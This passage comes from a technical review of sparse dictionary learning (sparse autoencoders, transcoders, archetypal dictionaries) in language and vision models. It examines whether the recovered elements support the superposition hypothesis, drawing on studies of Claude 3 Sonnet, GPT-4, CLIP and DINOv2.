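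Dead elements can leave an overcomplete dictionary with fewer live elements than dimensions. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports that standard training on residual-stream activations left more than 99% of the elements dead, even with that second loss. The reconstructions could still explain more than 60% of the variance. At an expansion factor of 4, a dictionary with 99% of its elements dead has one live element for every 25 dimensions.

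### What the experimenter puts in

Templeton and colleagues present dictionary learning as the natural approach for anyone who accepts the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. If a layer adds up a few directions from a long list, an algorithm that looks for such a list may find it, but it will also return a list when the layer doesn't work that way.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from these hypotheses to study the image network DINOv2. Their dictionary has 32,000 elements for a width of 768, with 8 active per token on average. The dictionary size and the number of active elements are settings, like the figures that Yeung and colleagues chose. The angles between the elements aren't set in advance, and the loss has no term for them, so we can learn something about the layer by measuring them that we can't learn by counting the elements.

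The number of features found depends strongly on the chosen dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million elements on the same layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Excluding dead elements, they had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million. If the method could find only a fixed number of features in that layer, these counts would level off as the dictionaries grew, but they don't over this range.

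Sparse codes also appear before any learning. When Olshausen and Field left their basis functions random and only chose sparse coefficients for them, most coefficients were already near zero and a few were large. Kurtosis measures this pattern and is zero for a bell curve. The sparsity penalty alone produced a kurtosis of 7, and training on photographs raised it to 20. Networks with random weights are a useful baseline for sparse autoencoders for the same reason.

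Sparse autoencoders also assume, less obviously, that activation vectors are unrelated. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the BatchTopK objective is equivalent to assuming that the codes for different samples are independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring patches of an image, or the same patch at consecutive denoising steps, clearly violate this assumption.

Even on data that meet the main assumptions, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) built vectors of width 64 from 256 known directions, with an average of four to eight active at a time. He trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty, most with exactly 256 elements. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered the full set, and only 0.42% of the possible matches between a true direction and an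 element reached a cosine similarity of 0.95. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing. The test was hard, since the √(k/m) rule gives a typical interference of 0.25 to 0.35, and it didn't cover TopK or JumpReLU.

### Transcoders, stored activations and archetypes

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that changes what the dictionary has to predict. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies it to the MLP, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sparse sum of directions. Each dictionary element pairs a direction to detect in the input with a direction to add to the output, so it describes a step of computation. The autoencoders of Surkov and colleagues instead reconstruct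 a block's update from that same update, so they describe what the block added but not what in its input led to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which each approximate one MLP, from cross-layer transcoders, whose elements also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Either kind may produce the same output as the original model through a different computation.

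Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build the dictionary from stored activation vectors, without gradient training. To encode a new vector, an algorithm called matching pursuit picks the stored vector that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left. If the final error exceeds a threshold, ITDA rescales the new vector to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. With one pick allowed, matching pursuit encodes the vector (5, 1) as sky at strength 5, leaving an error of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the dictionary would gain the element (0.98, 0.20).

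ITDA takes about 1% of the training time of a sparse autoencoder, and every dictionary element is labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. Its reconstructions were about as good as an autoencoder's or slightly worse on the small Pythia language models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2. The experimenter chooses the error threshold and the data, which determine the size of the dictionary. Each element is a whole activation vector, which in a layer with superposition is already a sum of several features. For example, (0.98, 0.20) is mostly sky with some of the remainder mixed in.

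Archetypal autoencoders were developed because ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn a different dictionary each time they are trained. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, then paired the elements of the resulting dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. For TopK on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between paired elements was 0.54. They interpret this as roughly half of the elements recurring across runs, but the average would be the same if the elements in every pair were about 57 degrees apart.

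To fix this, they require every element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Since averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, they first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, which also allows each element a small deviation, raised the average cosine to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, against 89.5% for TopK. Some of that agreement may come from the initialization, because the averaging weights in their pseudocode always start from the same fixed pattern, so runs that share cluster centres begin with identical dictionaries.

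Images with known contents give better evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had an element that was active only when the object was present. Standard autoencoders averaged 80 to 83% accuracy and archetypal ones 94 to 96%. An element that is never active would score 56 to 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the standard autoencoders had learned rather little about the objects.

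The constraint can exclude a feature's direction if that feature never occurs alone. For example, if every patch of fur in the data also includes some lighting and some background, every average of those patches does too, and the constraint may rule out the pure fur direction.

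## What sparse dictionaries have shown in language models

Much of the hope for sparse dictionaries in image generators comes from four studies of language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

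The table shows how large the dictionaries were and how much of the layer they captured. Three of the studies replaced the original activations with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Study | Where the activations came from | Dictionary elements | What the reconstruction kept |
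|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia residual streams, widths 512 and 1,024 | 0.5 to 8 times the width | Perplexity rose from 25 to 40 (one layer of Pythia-70M) |
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | 79% of the MLP's benefit to prediction with 4,096 elements, 94.5% with 131,072 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | Predictions as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |
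| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet residual stream, halfway through | 1, 4 and 34 million | At least 65% of the variance |

Since these studies, groups have released ready-made dictionaries for open models such as Gemma and Llama, and researchers have increasingly used transcoders to trace how elements in one layer affect later ones. The newer tools are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ameisen and others, who replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a cross-layer transcoder. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

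### What the elements respond to

One element in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element is active. This share rises from 25% when the element is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The neuron that tracks the element most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody looking at neurons alone would have found the element. The team also trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a matching element whose activations correlated with the first at 0.91.

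They chose that element because it was easy to check. To judge typical elements, one team member scored elements and neurons without knowing which was which, using text from the whole range of activation strengths. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median score was 12 for elements and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not guess what the neuron represented.

Cunningham and colleagues automated the scoring by having GPT-4 describe each element from passages that activated it, then having GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the element's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Dictionary elements scored higher than neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. Scores for individual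 elements were often modest. The first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Gao and colleagues warn that such scores can be too high. For example, a description that covered every use of "stop" scored well for a unit that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

At the scale of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found more abstract elements. One was active on a misspelled variable name, a division by zero and other bugs in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Others responded to a particular subject in many languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. For 82% of a random sample of elements, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the element.

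Of the five claims, this evidence best supports the first, that features are linear, at least in the weak form that many meaningful properties have a direction. It gives less support to the fourth, that the dictionary recovers the network's own features, because a direction that tracks a property closely may still differ from the one the network uses. Bricken and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one explanation for the muddled responses at low activation.

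### More elements than dimensions

Finding interpretable elements in a dictionary doesn't establish whether features outnumber dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer elements than the layer's width scored about as well on interpretability as overcomplete ones. But the smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which suggests that they missed some features.

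The number of distinct elements is better evidence of superposition. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live elements. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but published language models have widths in the thousands. Even if only one live element in a hundred were a separate feature, the features would far outnumber the dimensions.

That fraction is hard to know because larger dictionaries represent the same concepts with more, narrower elements, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one element for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 elements, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred elements that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco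 element became two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has a definite list of features, grouped in tight clusters, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. On this view a small dictionary is a coarse summary of the list, and choosing the "correct" size matters little. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) casts doubt on such a list with two experiments. The first moved elements from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only replaced similar elements, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The second trained a sparse autoencoder on the elements of another dictionary, and many of these split into simpler parts. For example, an element for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

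The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Describing Einstein takes three active elements if they are general, but only one if it is dedicated to him. A dictionary with spare capacity therefore lowers its penalty by storing common combinations, whether or not the network treats them as units. The same pressure causes feature absorption, in which a general element stops responding to cases that a specific one covers. Barez and colleagues describe an element for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because an element for that word has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the general element as a detector would miss such words.

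Larger dictionaries also leave gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found dictionary elements for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Across animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, they found that a concept has an even chance of having its own dictionary element when its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of live elements. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live elements. A combination of elements can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, an element for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state together pick out New York City.

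Polysemantic neurons don't show how many features a model has either. Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that turns on for two features, even though the model can't tell them apart.

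The four studies make it plausible that language models hold more features than dimensions, but they don't give a feature count that would stay the same if the dictionary size changed.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

In each of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 elements were active per token on average, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This is good evidence that much of the activation is a sparse sum, although the sparsity is partly a result of the training penalty.

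A larger dictionary may not explain the rest. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls smoothly as dictionaries grow, but their curves fitted much better when they included some error that would remain at any dictionary size. They suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise or have a different kind of structure. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

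The choice of measure changes how complete a dictionary looks. A common measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. The 16-million-element dictionary for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure, but even a poor reconstruction scores well because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model. Using this dictionary's reconstruction reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

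### Steering and deletion

The dictionary is trained only on a layer's activations, not on what later layers do with them, so the effect of changing an element is an independent test of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues fixed elements at chosen values while the model ran. With the Golden Gate Bridge element at ten times its highest natural value, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Raising the element for code errors to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to −5 times its maximum made the model respond to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

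These values are far outside the range the layer normally produces. Removing an element that is naturally active is a gentler test. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic element to zero on Arabic text, and the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The elements for wanting to be alone and for sadness did the most to make it answer "sad" rather than "happy".

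Cunningham and colleagues tested whether dictionary elements isolate a specific behaviour better than other directions. A model should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The team ran a version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and copied the values of selected elements from that run into the original one. Moving the answer equally close to "Vanessa" took fewer elements than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

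Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested sparse autoencoders more strictly on the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small, using a dictionary built from labels for the two names and their order as a benchmark. The autoencoders found interpretable elements but controlled the model less well than the labelled dictionary. When two relevant properties differed even slightly in strength, the autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger one. They also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into many elements with no clear meaning.

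Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a direction with two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction carries the concept's signal into the inactive part, which alters the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

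The interventions are therefore strong evidence that later layers respond to many dictionary elements, and moderate evidence that the network relies on them in ordinary use.

### Features with more than one dimension

Each element of a standard dictionary is a single direction, but some features need several. Engels and others reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent it. They found the circles by grouping related dictionary elements. They also showed that the models use the circles to work out, for example, which day falls two days after Monday, because changing the position on the circle changed the answer.

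The months also formed a circle in the toy model of Prieto and colleagues, where ordinary word statistics were enough to produce it. Such circles make it harder to count the features in a real model. Twelve dictionary elements for twelve months would look like twelve features in superposition, but they could equally be twelve points on one two-dimensional feature. Newer dictionaries are designed to avoid this ambiguity by fitting small subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Circular features are evidence against the strong form of the linear hypothesis but not against superposition, since two-dimensional features can overlap too.

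### Simple baselines and the replies to them

In 2025, researchers began comparing dictionaries with simpler tools, with disappointing results. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and others, tested ways to steer a language model towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap on CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a given language while staying on topic. The usual baseline takes the average activation on texts with the desired property, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the difference to the layer's activations. This method scored 84.5 when calculated on the raw activations and 42.3 when calculated on the dictionary's elements. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for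 the whole gap.

Dictionaries have also given little gain in probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a known property from activations. Some studies found that classifiers did better with dictionary elements than with raw activations, but much of that advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and others gave the raw-activation classifiers a better way to combine information across tokens.

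Defenders of dictionaries reply that the steering tests chose the wrong elements. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that the elements that respond most to a concept are often not the ones that make the model produce it. The sentence about John is an example. Apart from the element for wanting to be alone, its most active elements responded to the words "be" and "alone", and neither contributed much to the output "sad". Arad and colleagues found that choosing elements by their effect on the output improved steering two to three times and made it competitive with methods that use labelled examples.

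In another reply that year, Peng and others argued that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. To use a probe or a difference of averages, someone must first name the concept and collect examples. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for bugs in code without anyone specifying that concept in advance. This is a good reason to keep using dictionaries, but it isn't evidence of superposition.

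### The standing of the hypothesis in late 2026

Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that for large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They take the millions of recovered elements, and the success of some interventions, as evidence that meaning lies along directions more than in single neurons, but not as proof that features outnumber dimensions.

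Even a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not contain the directions the network uses. If a layer's activations really are sparse sums of directions from a fixed list, an algorithm can provably recover the list when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. But if many of them overlap heavily, different combinations can produce the same activation vector, and reconstruction error can't show which one the network used. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, where many features are related. Retraining a dictionary from a different random start often changes more than half of its elements, as one would expect if several lists fit about equally well.

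Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about how a model works. They rate a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also needs controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes to the same output. By that standard, most of the steering results from 2023 and 2024 provide moderate evidence. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition of a layer, not as its true features.

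## Sparse dictionaries in networks that recognise images

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are its best understood neurons, but researchers had found none for some orientations. A sparse dictionary can show whether the layer still represents curves at those orientations, along directions that do not align with any single neuron.

### Curve detectors between the neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on five early layers, using two to eight times as many dictionary elements as neurons. Gorton then presented synthetic curves at many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each neuron and each element responded. Some elements behaved like the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those the neurons covered.

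The dictionary also split up neurons that had been hard to interpret. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. Its three main dictionary elements were a detector for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third element weakened and the other two grew stronger.

These results show that some interpretable features of InceptionV1 don't correspond to single neurons. They don't show that features outnumber neurons, because Gorton presents examples and doesn't count features against dimensions. The new curve detectors also have a simple explanation without superposition. Orientation varies continuously, so a curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations may excite both, and the sum of the two neurons is then a detector for it. Any number of such detectors can be defined without using more dimensions.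 The neuron that responds to two orientations is a better candidate for superposition, though two features can share a neuron even in a layer with enough dimensions to represent them separately, as fur and wheels did.

These layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. For the curve layer, Gorton first trained a dictionary on the branch with the largest concentration of curve neurons, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. A later dictionary for the whole layer contradicted this, since even the most specialised element had only about 80% of its positive weight on that branch. A dictionary for one branch therefore misses part of many features. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also gives examples of superposition across layers.

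### From Brazil to woodwind instruments

Most later studies use vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. These networks usually add a class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to summarise the whole image. Researchers most often study CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained sparse dictionaries on patch activations from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and DINOv2. Each dictionary had 24,576 elements, 32 times the activation width of 768. One CLIP element was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to accidents in photographs of cars and planes and in cartoons. The DINOv2 element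 closest to the Brazil one responded most strongly to lamps.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned abstract categories from captions and that DINOv2 lacks these categories. But their evidence is a manual search, and a dictionary can lack an element for something the network represents. For example, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked elements for many London boroughs that the model represents.

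A more systematic check uses the hierarchy that organises the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained a dictionary on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each element, they listed the categories that activated it and found the smallest branch of the hierarchy that contained them all. The element's score is the share of that branch's categories that activate it. An element that is active on every kind of whale in ImageNet and on nothing else scores 1.

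Of 491,520 elements, 479 scored above 0.99, or fewer than one in a thousand. Only 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 neurons scored that high, so chance doesn't explain the elements' scores. An element for a single category also scores 1, so the most informative cases are the 90 elements in layer 36 that each covered a group of categories, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

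Both studies test interpretability but not overcompleteness. Their dictionaries all had at least eight times as many elements as dimensions, so neither study had a smaller one for comparison.

### Does the dictionary have to be larger than the layer?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues trained dictionaries on the class token of a large CLIP model, at four layers and at the final output, with about 20 elements active per image. They varied the dictionary size from 1 to 64 times the width, so of these studies, theirs comes closest to testing overcompleteness.

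They also introduced a monosemanticity score. A second network, usually DINOv2, turns each test image into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how alike the images are. An element's score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by the product of the element's activations on the two images. An element that is active only on close-ups of koalas therefore scores near 1. People judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and they agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and over 90% when they were far apart.

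The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries. The scores are for the final output, where the neurons averaged 0.01.

| Elements per dimension | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, layer 11 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Explained variance, final output | 70.1% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Average score | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Best score | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

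A dictionary with as many elements as dimensions scored far higher than the neurons. With larger dictionaries, the average score rose slightly and then fell back, while the best score kept rising. As Cunningham and colleagues found in language models, a dictionary did not need to be overcomplete to have interpretable elements.

The explained variance is more informative. At the final output, going from one to four elements per dimension raised it by seven points, and a further sixteenfold increase raised it by two. At layer 11 there was no gain. A larger dictionary should explain more variance in a layer with many more features than dimensions, so the lack of gain at layer 11 is evidence against superposition in that class token, at least of a kind that 20 active elements can describe. The gain at the output is only weak evidence for superposition, because a larger dictionary can also fit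 better by storing common combinations. Layer 11 may also be a poor place to look, because Olson and colleagues found that the class token of DINOv2 carries almost no information in early layers.

Olson and colleagues also separated the effect of sparsity from that of dictionary size by training linear classifiers on dictionary codes instead of the networks' own output vectors. When they removed the sparsity penalty but kept the large dictionary, accuracy was about the same as with the original vectors. With the penalty, the DINOv2 codes did slightly better than the original vectors on ordinary ImageNet photographs (83.8% against 83.2%) and clearly better on a set of deliberately difficult ones (61.8% against 58.2%), but much worse on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions (66.3% against 75.2%). Codes for CLIP did better on three of the five test sets, and codes for the classifier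 ResNet did worse on all five.

### What the monosemanticity score measures

The neurons' low scores partly reflect how the score works. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A neuron whose activation varies across all images therefore gives nearly every image some weight, and its score is close to the average similarity between two random images, whatever its strongest images show. The neurons' scores fit this explanation, since they barely differed (mean 0.0135, standard deviation about 0.0003). The four inner layers are points in the residual stream, so a random rotation of the layer would be just as natural a baseline as its neurons.

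The score also depends on the network that judges similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine between images of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. With CLIP as the judge, any two images look fairly alike, so scores rise without the elements being more specific. In the appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replacing DINOv2 with CLIP as the judge raised the neurons' average score from 0.01 to 0.48, while dictionary elements at the final output scored about 0.6.

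Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second network. It takes the images that activate a dictionary element and measures how much their lists of active elements overlap. Its correlation with the older score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings for DINOv3 and varied more for CLIP. It also showed smaller differences between networks than the older score. It too measures interpretability. All their dictionaries were overcomplete.

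### How many elements are active at once

*Prisma* reported that dictionaries for CLIP need far more active elements than those for language models. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 elements on the residual stream at every layer of a CLIP model of width 768. With an L1 penalty, between 300 and 700 elements were active on each patch, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token in published dictionaries for GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the picture, where the main object usually is, had more active elements than those near the edge. The class token was about as sparse as text in the early layers and became denser around layers 6 and 7.

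The highest of these counts say little about sparsity, because 700 active elements is close to the width of 768, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

The comparison with GPT-2 would be stronger at equal explained variance, because the experimenter heavily influences L0. Pach and colleagues allowed far fewer active elements, and their dictionaries left 21 to 30% of the variance unexplained at CLIP's final output. Such a dictionary describes the part of the activation that is a sparse sum, but it can't show whether the rest is also a sparse sum.

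One reason for the high count is that a patch's vector encodes more than the patch's own content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two crops from the same image, shifted by a single patch, so that most patches appeared in both. They trained dictionaries with 32 elements per dimension and 30 active, then measured how far each element's activity moved across the shared patches. Most elements stayed on the same content, but a separate group moved to other places even though the shared pixels were identical. They then removed each group in turn and tested the network on several tasks. The results indicated that the stable elements mainly carry fine spatial detail and the unstable ones mainly carry information about the overall scene.

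An element that is active on a patch of fur may therefore indicate a dog elsewhere in the picture. Ro and colleagues studied the kind of information an element carries, so their result isn't evidence about the number of features. It supports the earlier suggestion that attention adds information about the rest of the image to each position.

### Changing what the network sees

Stevens and colleagues test whether a network uses an element by encoding each patch's vector, setting aside the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, changing the element, and adding that part back. Any change in the output then comes from the element and not from poor reconstruction. This is one of the controls that Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for.

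They applied this to a classifier for 200 bird species that reads CLIP's class token. Suppressing an element for blue feathers changed the classifier's answer for one photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing an element for yellow feathers changed another answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing an element for sand made a second classifier, which labels every patch, change "sand" to "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the rest of the scene barely changed.

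Stevens and colleagues take that last result to mean that the elements are nearly independent of one another. If suppression means setting an element to zero, this is a weak test of overlap, because patches where the element is already inactive don't change. The examples are also hand-picked, but they show that later layers respond to these elements in the expected way.

Joseph and colleagues measured how common such elements are. They fixed an element at a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. They sampled 12,000 elements in layer 11. Of these, 1,322 had a clear effect, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as dragons. Many others did little or spread their effect over hundreds of words.

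Steering a quarter of the dictionary elements in that layer (about 12,300) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. That is about 22 elements for each word reached, compared with 4 neurons. The dictionary's advantage comes from the number of directions it offers, and the right comparison would be an equal number of random directions. The result doesn't test overcompleteness, because the experimenters chose the size of the dictionary.

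Suppressing dictionary elements on real tasks gives more convincing evidence. When CLIP classifies celebrity photographs by gender, blond hair misleads it. Setting the blond-hair elements to zero raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while setting neurons to zero raised it to 78.9% at best. CLIP is also misled by words written across a picture. Suppressing 495 elements related to written text, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three benchmarks of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 points.

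Changing dictionary elements in CLIP can also change the output of a language model that takes its visual input from CLIP. Pach and colleagues had LLaVA, one such model, write a love poem with a blank white image as input. As they raised the value of a single pencil element, the poem turned into one about pencils. When they lowered elements for knives or laptops, LLaVA stopped mentioning those objects but still described the others.

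### Tests against human labels

A dictionary element that looks meaningful may still fail to track the concept it seems to represent. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 with human image labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

First they look for the elements that best match each label, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images activating the element that have the label) with recall (the share of labelled images that activate the element). Because a dictionary may split one concept among several elements, they build up a group, starting with the best element. They remove the labelled images it covers, add the element that best matches what is left, and repeat until the group's F1 score no longer improves.

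Suppose 100 images carry the label "striped belly". One element is active on 40 of them and on no other image, which gives an F1 score of 0.57. A second is active only on another 40 of them. Together they score 0.89. A method that allowed only one element per label would understate how well the dictionary represents the concept.

An element can still match a label by responding to something that accompanies it, such as the background of the photograph. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one property, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. The elements for the old property should switch off and those for the new one should switch on.

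Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the edits. Part of the gain in matching comes simply from having more candidates, since a larger dictionary matches labels better even when its weights are random. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary. Of the measures they examined, only their own two reliably separated trained dictionaries from untrained ones. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

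This test of dictionary size is evidence against treating each additional element as another feature that the network uses. It doesn't estimate how many features there are, since a large but poorly trained dictionary could give the same result even if the network had very many features. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries to follow a network through its training, and they accordingly call the elements only candidate features.

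### Reading pictures through a language model's dictionary

Labelling the elements of a visual dictionary is slow and often ambiguous, whereas many dictionaries for language models already have labels. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could use those dictionaries to interpret pictures. They worked with systems like LLaVA, in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a linear layer called the projector converts the vectors into the format a language model uses, and the language model writes about the picture.

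They kept the encoder, the language model and its text dictionary fixed, and trained only the projector. The training loss combined the system's error in answering questions and describing images with the text dictionary's error in reconstructing the image tokens inside the language model. The second term pushes the projector to map images to representations that the dictionary can reconstruct.

A separate language model judged whether the labels of the most active elements matched what was in the picture. The match rate was roughly three times that of ordinary training. Without the extra loss, image tokens still came to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma, but not in those of Llama 3.1. Adding the loss slightly lowered the smallest Gemma model's scores on most benchmarks and raised Llama's on most.

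Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the image token that most strongly activated an object's label lay inside the box people had drawn around that object. With the smallest Gemma model, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for the I-JEPA encoder and 20% for CLIP. CLIP's low figure fits Ro and colleagues' finding that some of its elements don't match the content of their patch. Subtracting an element's direction from an object's tokens made the language model miss that object, and adding another element's direction replaced the object, for instance a dog with a cat. These edits were 35% better at removing objects and 47% better at replacing them than the best methods that steer the image encoder.

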